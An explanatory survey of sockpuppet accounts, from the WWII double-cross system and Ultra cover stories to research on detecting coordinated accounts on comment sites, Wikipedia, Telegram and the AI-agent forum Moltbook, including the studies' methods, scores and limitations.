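This care may not explain why the network survived, because the Germans also believed agents whose operators took much less. MI5 once ran an agent badly on purpose, hoping the Germans would realise that he was under British control and so trust the others more. Masterman calls the mistakes "crass and blatant", but the Germans went on trusting the agent. A fabricator in Spain or Portugal, known to the British as Ostro, invented agents in England and supplied the Germans with reports from them based on rumour and guesswork. He had nothing like MI5's organisation behind him, yet MI5 worried that Berlin might believe him over MI5's own agents.

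Officers of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, had strong reasons not to examine their agents too closely. Any officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his reputation and probably his income depended on them. If Berlin doubted an agent, the officer who ran him would do almost anything to defend him. Officers could also easily excuse a wrong prediction by supposing that the Allies had changed their plan or that an Allied cover plan had fooled an honest spy. Either explanation was easier to accept than the possibility that someone the Abwehr had paid generously had deceived it for years.

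By August 1944 Pujol's network had sent some 400 secret letters and about 2,000 long wireless messages. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (full)*, on a history blog, asks why the committee allowed such heavy transmission, especially from Garbo. A real spy who spent that long on the air could expect British direction finders to locate him, so Garbo's continued freedom was a reason to suspect him, however well the sub-agents' stories were constructed.

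MI5 could also check whether its deception was working, which hardly any other operator can do. Decrypted German messages showed which reports reached Berlin and whether anyone there believed them. MI5 had kept Brutus, a Polish double agent, out of strategic deception for fear that the Germans distrusted him. In January 1944 the decrypts settled an argument about him by showing that the Germans did not distrust him. Someone running personas on a forum would need to read the moderators' private messages to have the same advantage.

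The network came closest to exposure because MI5 received information it would have been safer without. In 1943 an Abwehr officer code-named Artist began helping the British, and he told them enough to catch Garbo if they had not already controlled him. If Artist fled to Britain, the Germans would expect Garbo to be arrested, and if he wasn't, they would realise that the British controlled him. MI5 therefore left Artist in Lisbon. Garbo's case officer, Harris, was worried enough to recommend in February 1944 that MI5 not use Garbo for the invasion deception at all. In early May the Germans tricked Artist into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany, but the invasion began before they had made sense of his affairs. The archive catalogue in *British official records* shows that defections from the Abwehr threatened the network again after D-Day, and that Harris drew up contingency plans.

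Failures usually leave thinner records than this. Under MI5's control, a Belgian doctor known as the Weasel wrote secret letters to the Germans and never got a reply. MI5 thought he had probably slipped a warning into the letters. Masterman gives the case two sentences. His book also reached the public partly because it tells what he calls a "success story", which he hoped would restore some confidence in the secret services. He acknowledges the luck involved and says that such a combination of circumstances will surely not happen again.

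Even the size of the success is uncertain. Thames & Hudson credits Garbo's message of 9 June with halting German reinforcements on their way to Normandy. Masterman agrees that German troop movements fit this view but considers it pointless to ask how much the agents contributed compared with fake radio traffic, dummy landing craft and the rest of the plan.

### Cover for the decrypts

British commanders faced a similar problem with Ultra, the intelligence from decrypting the enemy's most secure ciphers, above all those of the Enigma machine. They could act on it only if the enemy could suppose it had come from somewhere else. When decrypts gave the route of an Axis supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British would first send a reconnaissance aircraft and let the ships' crews see it before the attack.

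The flight provided a possible source, but the attack still depended on the decrypt, so the rule does not meet the stricter condition of noninterference. It protected the secret from an enemy who investigated each sinking separately, but an enemy who counted how often a patrol came first might have become suspicious. Suppose a routine patrol would find a given convoy one time in five. If a patrol found each of six convoys before the British sank them, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of that is 0.2⁶, or about one in 15,600.

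F. W. Winterbotham, who organised the units that took decrypts to commanders in the field, wrote in *The Ultra Secret* (1974) that the British once sank a convoy from Naples without time to arrange a flight to spot it first. The Germans became suspicious, so the British sent a message, in a cipher they expected the Germans to break, congratulating an invented agent in Naples. This gave the Germans a false explanation for knowledge that came from decrypts. The story needs some caution because Winterbotham wrote largely from memory, and historians have rejected his account of the bombing of Coventry.

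Masterman gives a better-documented example of the same discipline. Zigzag, a British safe-blower whom the Germans had trained as a saboteur, landed by parachute in December 1942 and gave himself up. MI5 already knew from secret sources about his training, equipment and false teeth. Because MI5 planned to send him back to the Germans, who might force him to talk, it had to work with him for weeks without letting him guess how much it knew.

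Ultra was kept so secret that until June 1942 several members of Masterman's committee did not officially know about it. They had to discuss how reliable an agent was without the most relevant evidence. Masterman says this made some of the discussions unreal.

The rule seems to have worked well. The German navy investigated its U-boat losses more than once and each time decided that its ciphers were safe, attributing the losses to causes such as radar or treachery. As with Garbo, though, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to British care and how much to German reluctance to accept that the ciphers had been broken.

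### Software for 500 personas

In June 2010 a US Air Force contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida advertised for "persona management" software, with licences for 50 users with ten personas each. MacDill houses the headquarters of Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East.

The requirements were mostly about appearances. Each persona needed a background, history and online presence that fitted its supposed culture and location. The personas had to seem to connect from different parts of the world, and each had to look like the same person over time. A user had to be able to run several from one workstation without a sophisticated adversary finding out.

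*The Guardian* reported in March 2011 that Ntrepid, a California company, had won the $2.76 million contract. A Central Command spokesman told the newspaper that the technology supported blogging on foreign-language websites to counter extremist propaganda outside the United States. He would not say whether the personas were already in use. According to *The Guardian*, the contract was thought to be part of Operation Earnest Voice, which began as psychological warfare in Iraq.

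Nothing in the published request required the software to track what each persona had learned, or to stop a user from repeating through one persona what another had heard in private. The closest requirement was a display of up-to-date local information for the user. That would help when a persona knows too little about where he claims to live, as with Pujol in Lisbon, but not with Colin and the bakery, since one person would still be reading the messages of all ten personas.

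Ten personas is also far more than the two important cases that Masterman would allow an officer, though a persona that comments on blogs needs much less looking after than a wartime double agent. Central Command may well have had rules about what its personas could say, but a purchasing notice wouldn't normally include them, and public accounts of the contract don't show whether its users kept even separate notes for each one.

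## Studies of sockpuppets run by people

The person behind several accounts is far more often an ordinary member of a website who has opened a second account than a spy or military contractor. Websites store these members' posts, votes and network addresses, so researchers have been able to study thousands of them at once.

### Nine comment sites

Disqus, which hosts comment sections for other websites, gave Kumar and colleagues a complete record of nine of these sections for their 2017 study. The sites included CNN, Breitbart, a baseball site and a pop music site, and the record covered 62.7 million posts in 2.1 million discussions.

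Before applying the rule described earlier, the researchers excluded the 5% of accounts that had used the most network addresses. They also excluded the busiest 5% of addresses, because a whole country may share one. They required at least three shared discussions because the pairs found with that minimum posted closest together and wrote posts of the most similar length. The rule produced 1,623 groups, most with just two accounts.

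Operators tended to open the second account early; in the median pair, the first account had made only 18% of its posts by then. Sockpuppets averaged 699 posts each, compared with 19 for ordinary users. For a fair comparison, the researchers matched each sockpuppet with an ordinary user who had posted about as often and in the same discussions.

Pairs of sockpuppets still posted in the same comment threads far more often than ordinary pairs, with an average of 6.57 shared threads compared with 0.33. The less active account voted on the busier one's posts 14.2 times on average, and the busier one returned only 4.5 votes. Nearly all the votes within pairs were positive (98.7%), but so were 95.2% of those between ordinary users, so the number of votes is much more revealing than whether they are positive.

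The researchers counted words of agreement and disagreement in replies, and found that one account supported the other in 30% of sockpuppet pairs, argued against it in 10%, and did neither in 60%. They suspect that some of the accounts that argued were meant to attract attention, or to discredit the opposing view by defending it badly.

Operators also made little effort to write like two different people. The two accounts' posts resembled each other more than either account's resembled the matched ordinary user's. Operators took more care to vary their display names, which other members could see, than their email addresses, which only the site's staff could see. The two accounts' display names were 25% more alike than those of random pairs, and their email addresses were 50% more alike.

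Kumar and colleagues then trained a program to find sockpuppets and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sockpuppet above a randomly chosen ordinary account. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The program scored 0.68 when judging one account at a time, and 0.91 when given one sockpuppet and two candidates for its partner. It scored 0.86 using only activity, such as how often two accounts appeared in the same threads, and 0.56 using only the community's reactions, such as downvotes and deletions.

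The score of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because one of the two candidates was always the partner, whereas a moderator would have to search through thousands of accounts. The program also used the number of shared threads as a clue, although the researchers had used shared discussions to define sockpuppets. Matching the ordinary users by discussion reduces this circularity but can't remove it.

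### Replies on a Hong Kong forum

Zheng, Lai and colleagues (2011), in *Detection of Sockpuppets in Online Discussion Forums*, had tried a much simpler method that ignored what people wrote and counted only who replied to whom. To test whether Tess is a sockpuppet supporting Ruth, for example, their score would be

score = r/a + r/w

where r is the number of Ruth's topics that Tess has replied to, a is the number of all topics Tess has replied to, and w is the number of people who replied to each of Ruth's topics, added up over all her topics. If Tess has replied to 20 topics, 18 of them Ruth's, and Ruth's topics drew 30 repliers in total, the score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. The maximum is 2, which means that Tess replies only to Ruth and nobody else replies to Ruth at all.

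The researchers applied this to more than 8 million posts from 2009 on Uwants, a popular Hong Kong forum. With a threshold of 1.5, the method reported 111 pairs. The researchers had no known answers to check against, so they read the posts to decide which pairs were real. They judged fewer than 34% to be correct, but this rose to more than 90% when they excluded accounts that had been active for longer than about a month.

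That exclusion makes sense for finding people who open two accounts to advertise a product and soon abandon both. But it would have excluded Ruth, Colin and Tess once they had been on the town forum for a few weeks.

### Wikipedia's investigations

Researchers often study sockpuppets on Wikipedia because the site keeps a public record of how sockpuppetry cases were decided. Any editor can accuse another by presenting evidence, and an administrator decides the case.

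Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, tested a program on 77 cases of suspected sockpuppetry, 41 of which administrators had confirmed. The program measured 239 features of the comments that editors leave on discussion pages, such as how often they use "my" or "the", write "i" for "I", or forget the space after a full stop. It judged each comment separately and then decided the case by majority vote. It was right in 68.8% of cases, while labelling every case as sockpuppetry would have been right in 53.2%. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for labelling every case as sockpuppetry.

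The same researchers expanded the collection to 623 cases, and the F-measure rose only to 0.73 (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013, *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*). They had started with around 700 cases but dropped about 80 because the editors had written nothing on discussion pages.

Lack of text is a bigger problem than those 80 cases suggest. For *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, a student project at Edinburgh, Mielinytė (2023) collected the names of 20,361 accounts that Wikipedia had blocked for sockpuppetry. Only 2,483 had ever contributed to an article's discussion page, so a detector that depends on those comments could not assess the other 88%. Among accounts that had contributed, the best program found 84.4% of the sockpuppets and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the innocent editors.

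Other researchers used behaviour instead, such as how long a new account waits before its first edit. Some of their results look suspiciously good. In 2016 Yamak and colleagues reported 99% accuracy, but Baamer and Boicu, in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia Using Machine Learning and Voting Classifiers*, found that similar accounts from the same group were in both the training and the test data. Mielinytė noticed that the published rates of correct and false alarms always added up to exactly one, which suggests a reporting mistake.

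Baamer and Boicu (2025) report 88% accuracy on about 116,000 accounts, using features such as account age and the digits in the account name. Their data came from an earlier project, in which Sakib (2022), in *Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, counts 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets. If the other 99,000 accounts were innocent, a program that cleared every account would have been right about 85% of the time, only about three percentage points below the reported result.

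Raszewski and De Kock made the test more realistic in 2025. Earlier programs had often trained on several of an operator's accounts, so they already had examples of how the operator's style varied. Raszewski and De Kock trained their program only on the operator's most active account, then tested whether it could recognise edits from the others. It used article titles and the short notes that editors attach to their edits.

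Their method, meta-learning, uses thousands of past investigations to find a starting point from which the program can adapt quickly to a new operator. They gathered 23,610 investigations, of which 13,549 had enough data to use. Meta-learning raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.79, and the program did as well with 10 to 20 sockpuppet edits as with more than 50. However, nearly a quarter of the edits had no note. Sockpuppets made 64% of these, so an empty note suggests a sockpuppet, but the program cannot distinguish a sockpuppet's empty note from anyone else's.

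Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish (2026), in *FISSION*, report an AUC of 0.95 on the same collection, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 75%. Their program cuts each account's history into consecutive pieces and learns to describe behaviour so that pieces from the same account get similar descriptions. It then uses these descriptions to classify each account as a sockpuppet or not. Raszewski and De Kock's program classified single edits instead, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

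Yang and colleagues' program may also have benefited from how Raszewski and De Kock gathered the data. They collected all the edits they could find by each sockpuppet, but only scattered edits by everyone else. The program uses the timing of an account's edits and their spread across pages, so it may partly have learned this difference in collection. The data also don't include which accounts shared an operator. One operator's accounts could therefore appear in both training and testing, and the program can classify an account as a sockpuppet but can't identify its operator.

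### One writer split in two

Pennekamp, Henze and colleagues (2019), in *Hi Doppelgänger*, looked for people using several names in the comments of *The Guardian*, *Spiegel Online* and *Zeit Online*. They had nearly 4.9 million comments but no known sockpuppets, so they created artificial ones by randomly splitting a real commenter's comments between two names. They then tested whether a program could match the two names by writing style.

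With 100 names and about 60 *Guardian* comments for each, the program scored 99.3% on a version of the F-measure that favours precision. It scored 91.0% with half as much text and 77.4% with a quarter as much. The researchers' scoring is generous because it gives full marks for every name that has no partner and is correctly left unmatched, so missing sockpuppets barely lowers the score when they are rare.

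The test is also easier than the real task, because someone who comments under one name has no reason to disguise their style halfway through. When the researchers applied the program to real accounts, the results were much less clear. By far the closest match they describe on the German site *Zeit Online* was between two accounts that wrote in English, and the researchers could tell from the quality of the English that they belonged to different people. Another account matched two others that did not match each other, which cannot be right if each match means a shared owner. The researchers asked the German sites about the suspected accounts but got no reply.

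In *Using Authorship Verification to Mitigate Abuse in Online Communities* (2022), Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt measured how the rarity of real matches affects a program that compares the writing style of Reddit accounts. The program had an AUC of 0.98. Its precision was 95% when half of the test pairs shared an author, but fell to 8% when one pair in 200 did, although its AUC and recall hardly changed. They advise using it only on pairs already suspected for other reasons.

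Weerasinghe and colleagues also examined accounts that Reddit suspected of belonging to a Russian influence operation. Writing style varied even within single accounts, probably because several people shared each one. An organisation that works in shifts may therefore be harder to detect by style than one person with two accounts. Later researchers have looked for [coordination across whole networks](#) or used language models to compare accounts.

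### Where the labels come from

All these scores depend on how someone decided which accounts shared an operator. Kumar and colleagues relied on network addresses, so they would miss an operator who used a separate connection for each account. They could also mistake a couple for one operator if the two often commented on the same articles in the evening from their home connection.

On Wikipedia, the sockpuppet label records an administrator's judgement. The Signpost (2022), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, praised a study of Russian disinformation for using bans as labels, because outside researchers then don't have to judge difficult cases themselves. But administrators still have to judge them, and Mielinytė points out that no single sign proves sockpuppetry and that administrators have to use their own judgement and intuition.

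Solorio and colleagues found investigators' remarks for four of the confirmed sockpuppets that their program had missed. In one case, an administrator had written only "Possible". Another case seemed to involve a "meat puppet", a second person acting under the first one's influence. The program may have been right that those two accounts had different writers, but its answer still counted as an error.

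Careful operators cause the opposite mistake, because sockpuppets that nobody has caught are treated as innocent accounts. When a program correctly flags one, the flag counts as a false alarm. The published scores therefore measure how well programs find the kind of sockpuppet that people or simple rules had already found.

Splitting real accounts avoids these problems, but the results depend on how researchers label the halves. Pennekamp and colleagues treated two halves of one person's comments as a pair with the same owner. Zheng and colleagues did the opposite when they tuned a second method, which was meant to find people with accounts on two forums. They split each of 500 authors' posts in half and labelled the halves as different people. For examples of one person with two accounts, they paired an author's posts with a sample of the same posts. The method made only 42 errors in 1,000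 pairs, but it had learned to recognise copied posts rather than a shared author.

### Accusing the wrong person

In Solorio and colleagues' larger collection, administrators had confirmed 305 accusations and rejected 105, or about a quarter, even though accusers had to present evidence. Raszewski and De Kock found that Wikipedia doesn't archive investigations of falsely accused editors together, so nobody seems to know the rejection rate for the whole site.

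Editors with a common interest are especially at risk of being falsely accused. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), from a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, grouped edits by meaning. One group contained nine editors and four sockpuppets, and the sockpuppets' edits all updated statistics on a page about relations between Russia and Ukraine. Anyone who accused the whole group would have accused more innocent editors than sockpuppets.

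In a case from April 2015, an accusation went further than its evidence. Richard Symonds, a volunteer Wikipedia administrator, blocked Contribsx, an account that had edited the page of Grant Shapps, a British Conservative politician. According to *Censure for Grant Shapps' Wikipedia accuser*, a BBC report copied by News Sniffer, Symonds told *The Guardian* that he believed Shapps either ran the account or directed whoever did. Shapps denied it. The Drum (2015) quotes a more cautious statement, in which Symonds could not say whether the account was Shapps's but believed it was a sockpuppet of an older account, Hackneymarsh.

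Even that weaker claim was hard to check because Hackneymarsh had been inactive for five years. Wikipedia's technical records usually go back only a couple of months, a former Wikipedia investigator explains in the University of Sydney's *Wikipedia sockpuppetry* (2015). A commentary published by the Oxford Internet Institute says Symonds admitted relying mainly on similar behaviour. Wikipedia later found no evidence connecting the account with "any specific individual" and revoked some of Symonds's permissions. Channel 4 News' *Grant Shapps* reports that a Wikipedia committee also criticised him for poor records and a conflict of interest.

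Similar behaviour can suggest that two accounts share an operator without showing who the operator is. IFTAS advises moderators to investigate discreetly and avoid public accusations. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, intends its detection models to support human reviewers rather than make decisions automatically.

### Which traces mattered most

On forums and comment sites, the strongest evidence that one person ran two accounts was how often the accounts met and replied to each other. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these interactions are the best way to find a sockpuppet's partner, and Zheng and colleagues' first method relied on them almost entirely. Of the four traces on the town forum, mutual support is the most similar to this evidence, although most pairs on the Disqus sites did not openly agree with each other.

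Wording seems to matter more on Wikipedia, where sockpuppets mainly edit articles instead of talking to each other. When Solorio and colleagues removed one group of features at a time, their program performed worst without common words such as "the" and "my". Timing helped less. In a test on 49 cases, adding the hour and weekday of each comment raised the F-measure from 0.69 to 0.72. The Disqus study can't show how much timing matters, because its definition of a sockpuppet already included posting close together.

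Hardly any of these studies measured whether a persona knew something it shouldn't. Solorio and colleagues used 239 features and Pennekamp and colleagues used 121,378, but none of them measure this. Most of these researchers could see only public posts.

The closest example is an anecdote from Hong Kong. On 7 December 2009, an account that Zheng and colleagues call Tom recommended a new product containing lutein, which he said was good for the eyes. Minutes later, another account, Jerry, replied that he had been taking it for three weeks. The same day, under another of Tom's posts about the product, Jerry asked how to get lutein. On 24 December, Tom asked what was good for the eyes, and Jerry recommended the product to him. Their operator made the opposite mistake to Colin's and forgot what each persona was already supposed to know. The researchers noticed this only because they read the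 posts of a pair that their reply score had already flagged.

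## Detecting coordinated accounts from timing and copied content

A person caught Jerry's slip by reading his posts, but reading the posts of a million accounts is impractical. Researchers who study whole platforms look for similarities that a computer can count, such as accounts that share the same links or post in the same minutes. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) combined many earlier techniques of this kind into one general method, which later researchers have extended or compared with their own methods.

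### From shared links to clusters

The researcher first chooses a behaviour that unrelated people rarely have in common. Pacheco and colleagues tried five on Twitter: account names that passed from one account to another, images, sequences of hashtags, retweets and posting times. The researcher then lists which accounts did what, leaving out those that did too little to compare. For retweets, Pacheco and colleagues left out accounts that had retweeted fewer than ten times.

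Suppose the moderator of the town forum, which has 1,000 accounts, looks for coordination by comparing the links that accounts share. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only three links. Of the 1,000 accounts, 500 have posted the council's minutes, 100 have posted a newspaper article, and four have posted an obscure blog about drainage. Ruth has posted the minutes and the blog, Harold the minutes and the article, and Colin all three.

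Colin therefore has two links in common with Ruth and two with Harold, but few people have posted the blog, so sharing it means more. The method gives each link a weight that grows with its rarity. One version is

weight = ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that posted the link. An account that posts a link twice gets double the weight. Each account then becomes a row of numbers:

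| | Minutes | Article | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.10 | 0 | 5.53 |
| Colin | 1.10 | 2.40 | 5.53 |
| Harold | 1.10 | 2.40 | 0 |

A common measure of how alike two rows are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The score is 0 for accounts with no links in common and 1 for accounts that post the same links in the same proportions. Ruth and Colin score 0.92, while Colin and Harold score 0.43. Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.82.

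The researcher then keeps only the most similar pairs of accounts and looks for clusters among them. If the pairs Ruth–Colin and Colin–Tess both remain, all three form one cluster, even if Ruth and Tess have little in common. A single false link can therefore join two unrelated groups.

The accounts in a cluster may also have no common operator. In posts from one day in October 2018, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found using hashtags contained 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever gun violence killed someone. The posts were coordinated, but the accounts presumably belonged to hundreds of people who had signed up for the app. Pacheco and colleagues warn that their method does not reveal whether coordination is genuine or what the intent behind it is.

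### Setting the threshold by chance

For images, retweets and posting times, Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5% or 1% of account pairs. Keeping a fixed share always flags some accounts, even on a forum where nobody coordinates. Pacheco and colleagues suggested that later work could compare each pair's similarity with what chance would produce, and Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) did so in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*.

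Their idea is to keep the number of links each account posted and the popularity of each link, but to shuffle who posted which. If B random trials produce β similarities at least as high as the real one, the pair's p-value is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

A low value means that two such accounts would rarely be this similar by chance. Shuffling everything would take too much computation, so Silva and colleagues approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels.

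Activity matters because busy accounts share many links by chance. Suppose a forum's members choose from 200 equally popular links. Ruth and Colin have each posted ten and have four in common, which gives a similarity of 0.4. Two members who each posted ten links would share four or more by chance only about once in 1,700 times. Two busier members have each posted 100 links and share 50. Their similarity is higher, at 0.5, but they would share 50 links on average by chance alone. Silva and colleagues found the same effect in data from a Cuban operation, where two pairs of accounts each had a similarity near 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, and the busier pair had one above 0.9.

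A threshold based on chance still needs to account for the number of pairs compared. If each of the 1,000 members had posted ten links, about 290 of the 499,500 pairs would share four or more by chance.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine information operations, using retweets, hashtags and links. About half of the 9,822 accounts in these operations were too inactive to assess. For the rest, the best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It was nearly perfect on a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, which means it tended to rank innocent accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own.

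One likely reason for such failures is that the shuffling ignores people's interests. Two strangers who both hate the car park will share more links than random members would, and the method will count the excess as evidence of coordination. Silva and colleagues also multiply p-values across behaviours and across each account's partners. Like the four traces on the town forum, these p-values are not independent, so the researchers use the products to rank accounts, not as probabilities.

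### Campaigns that reword and translate

Pacheco and colleagues expected in 2020 that operators would use language models such as GPT-2 to reword their messages, which is partly why they chose to compare hashtags. Much better models are now cheap, but *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) describes groups of accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that still post the same wording repeatedly.

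*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much rewording affects detection on Telegram, where a channel's owner broadcasts messages to subscribers. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels that covered the wars involving Gaza and Iran in 2025. Because nobody knows which real channels share an operator, they added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional claim.

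The researchers varied the campaigns in 20 ways and generated each variation three times. In some, every channel posted the same text. In others, each channel reworded the text, half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, or each channel made the claim in its own voice. The channels posted either within five minutes of each other or across six hours.

The three simplest detectors each worked only when the campaign had the feature they searched for. Searching for identical text found copied campaigns perfectly, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, no better than guessing, when the channels reworded their posts. Searching for channels that often posted in the same two minutes scored at least 0.95 on synchronised campaigns but 0.42 to 0.54 on staggered ones. Searching for shared links worked perfectly, but only when there were links to find. A detector that looked for similar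 words did better on reworded posts, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 when the claim involved a distinctive invented name, but only 0.63 when the campaign had five channels.

A fifth detector compared the meanings of messages, using a model that turns each message into a list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The detector scored 1.00 on every campaign that pushed its claim four times a day on each channel, including the translated campaigns.

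Detection was much worse when the channels spread a vague rumour only once a day. The AUC was still 0.94 when the channels reworded the claim and 0.87 when each used its own voice, but the ten most suspicious channels included, on average, one real member in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The rest were innocent channels that had even more in common with each other.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these campaigns, but it would also flag more innocent channels, especially in some communities. To find 80% of the channels in the campaign that used separate voices, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the innocent channels. These included 29% of the channels that collect and relay open-source intelligence, 27% of those aligned with Iran and 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The channels most at risk were those that repeat the same news agencies or echo each other. *Detecting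 Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers, found that the Russian-language channel Rybar had the most repetitive content on most events. The researchers treat this as a warning against relying on one measure, since a channel with a narrow range of topics will repeat itself anyway.

The detector responds to a shared message, whoever is behind it. It found the invented campaigns because all their channels made the same claim, but ten sincere supporters of a cause might do that too. Real campaigns may be easier or harder to find, because the invented channels were only two weeks old and the same model wrote for all of them.

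Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which one language model played 100 ordinary channels. They expected this to be a harder test, but every detector failed outright. The one that compared meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61. The invented channels posted more cover material here, which weakened the signal, but the bigger problem was that the ordinary channels sounded alike. Their typical similarity score with other channels was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for real ones.

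The simulation may exaggerate, because real people who write with AI still have their own news and opinions. But the researchers suggest that campaigns will stand out less as more ordinary posts come from language models. Some simulated channels also adopted a campaign's claim after reading it and then looked like members of the campaign. In two runs with a reworded campaign, the detector flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had been persuaded this way.

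### Changes in an account's habits

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured how much each account's habits changed from one session to the next, a signal that does not depend on wording. Their theory was that accounts under common direction might change in similar ways.

The researchers wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and dots for pauses. A second string recorded what each post contained, such as text, links or images. They cut the strings wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour and measured how much each piece differed from the one before. An account that did similar things every evening would have mostly small differences. The spread of these differences gave 20 numbers for each account, and a program classified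 the account by finding the labelled accounts with the most similar numbers.

The program had an average F-measure of 0.88 on 32 information operations from Twitter, compared with 0.76 for a method based on posting times, 0.56 for one based on hashtags and 0.53 for one based on retweets. It scored 0.97 on the Iranian operation where Silva and colleagues' method had failed.

This comparison favours the new program, which classified each account using every other labelled account from the same operation. It was identifying further members of a known campaign, whereas Pacheco and colleagues' method needs no labels. The researchers also tried several settings and reported the best score. They used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, so precision would be lower on a platform where campaign accounts are rare.

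On a network of 1,140 automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts, two of the three older methods did better than tracking changes in habits. Retweets and posting times each gave an F-measure of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for changes in habits and 0.34 for hashtags. The AI-written text varied, but the accounts still shared similar content and posted at noticeably different times from human users.

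### Many agents, few owners

All these methods flag unusual regularity, which makes less sense on a site where every account is supposed to be a program. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that people set up and register. One person could run many agents there, and two research teams have tried to estimate how many were coordinated.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied the first nine days and found at least one sign of coordination in 3,734 of 27,270 agents, or 13.7%. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, used Moltbook data from January to March and flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66.1%. They call these agents puppets. The two teams counted very different things:

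| Study | Sign | Found | Compares different agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Identical posts under different names | 4,300 repeated posts | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Active in mostly the same ten-minute periods | 160 pairs | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Names that differ only by a number | 301 groups | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replies to its own posts | 1,183 agents | No |
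| Lu and colleagues | More than 847 posts | 410 agents | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Three or more posts in a row, each less than a second apart | 98,504 agents | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Nearly identical posts | 80,960 agents | Not necessarily |
| Lu and colleagues | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 agents | Yes |

At least 99.6% of the agents that Lu and colleagues flagged had posted in rapid bursts or repeated themselves. Either sign suggests automated posting, but Moltbook is meant for automated posting, and a person with a single agent could trigger both. The longer period also gave each agent more chances to trigger a sign. Lu and colleagues checked 200 flagged agents by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct, but they could hardly have confirmed that any two agents had the same operator without knowing who owned them.

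The count of 27 agents that posted together is not a good estimate of common control either, because the rule only flags groups of more than ten. Ruth, Colin and Tess could post in the same second every night without being flagged.

Zhang and colleagues' figure is closer to what a moderator would want to know, but it too includes weak evidence. An agent's replies to itself are not evidence that its operator runs a second agent. If none of the 1,183 agents that replied to themselves showed another sign of coordination, leaving them out would reduce the total to 9.4%. The largest case of copying was a line of code for creating a cryptocurrency token, which appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. One operator may have posted every copy, but unrelated people who wanted the token would presumably have posted the same line.

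Shared software can also make unrelated accounts look synchronised. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that many agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. Two unrelated agents that happened to start at the same time on the same schedule could stay synchronised for days. In Zhang and colleagues' closest pair, both agents were active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute periods in which either posted. That overlap is striking, but a fair test would compare it with the overlap between other agents on the same schedule.

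Li makes the most detailed case for a single operator. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of the comments in Li's data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the median wait for a first comment on Moltbook was 16 seconds, so independent programs watching for new posts would often comment close together too. The short gap is therefore weaker evidence than it would be on a human forum, where it would be very strong. Independent programs less easily explain why nearly all of the four accounts' comments came on one day, 5 February.

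A search for copied text would probably have missed these accounts. Each account's comments were more varied than a typical agent's, with an average similarity of 0.16 compared with 0.26. Li thinks a single operator gave them deliberately varied instructions, but concedes there may have been several.

Ownership records could in principle settle such questions. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register, and most agents never posted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) counts only 20,894 that had posted by 2 February. If Wiz's 17,000 owners ran all of these, they would average just over one active agent each, although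 a few owners could still have had hundreds.

*Form Without Function* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Wiz. Moltbook requires a person to claim each agent through an X account, which is shown on the agent's profile, as *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) explains. Of the 106,916 X accounts in the data for *Form Without Function*, 99.99% had claimed exactly one agent, which the paper takes as proof that Moltbook had no bot farms.

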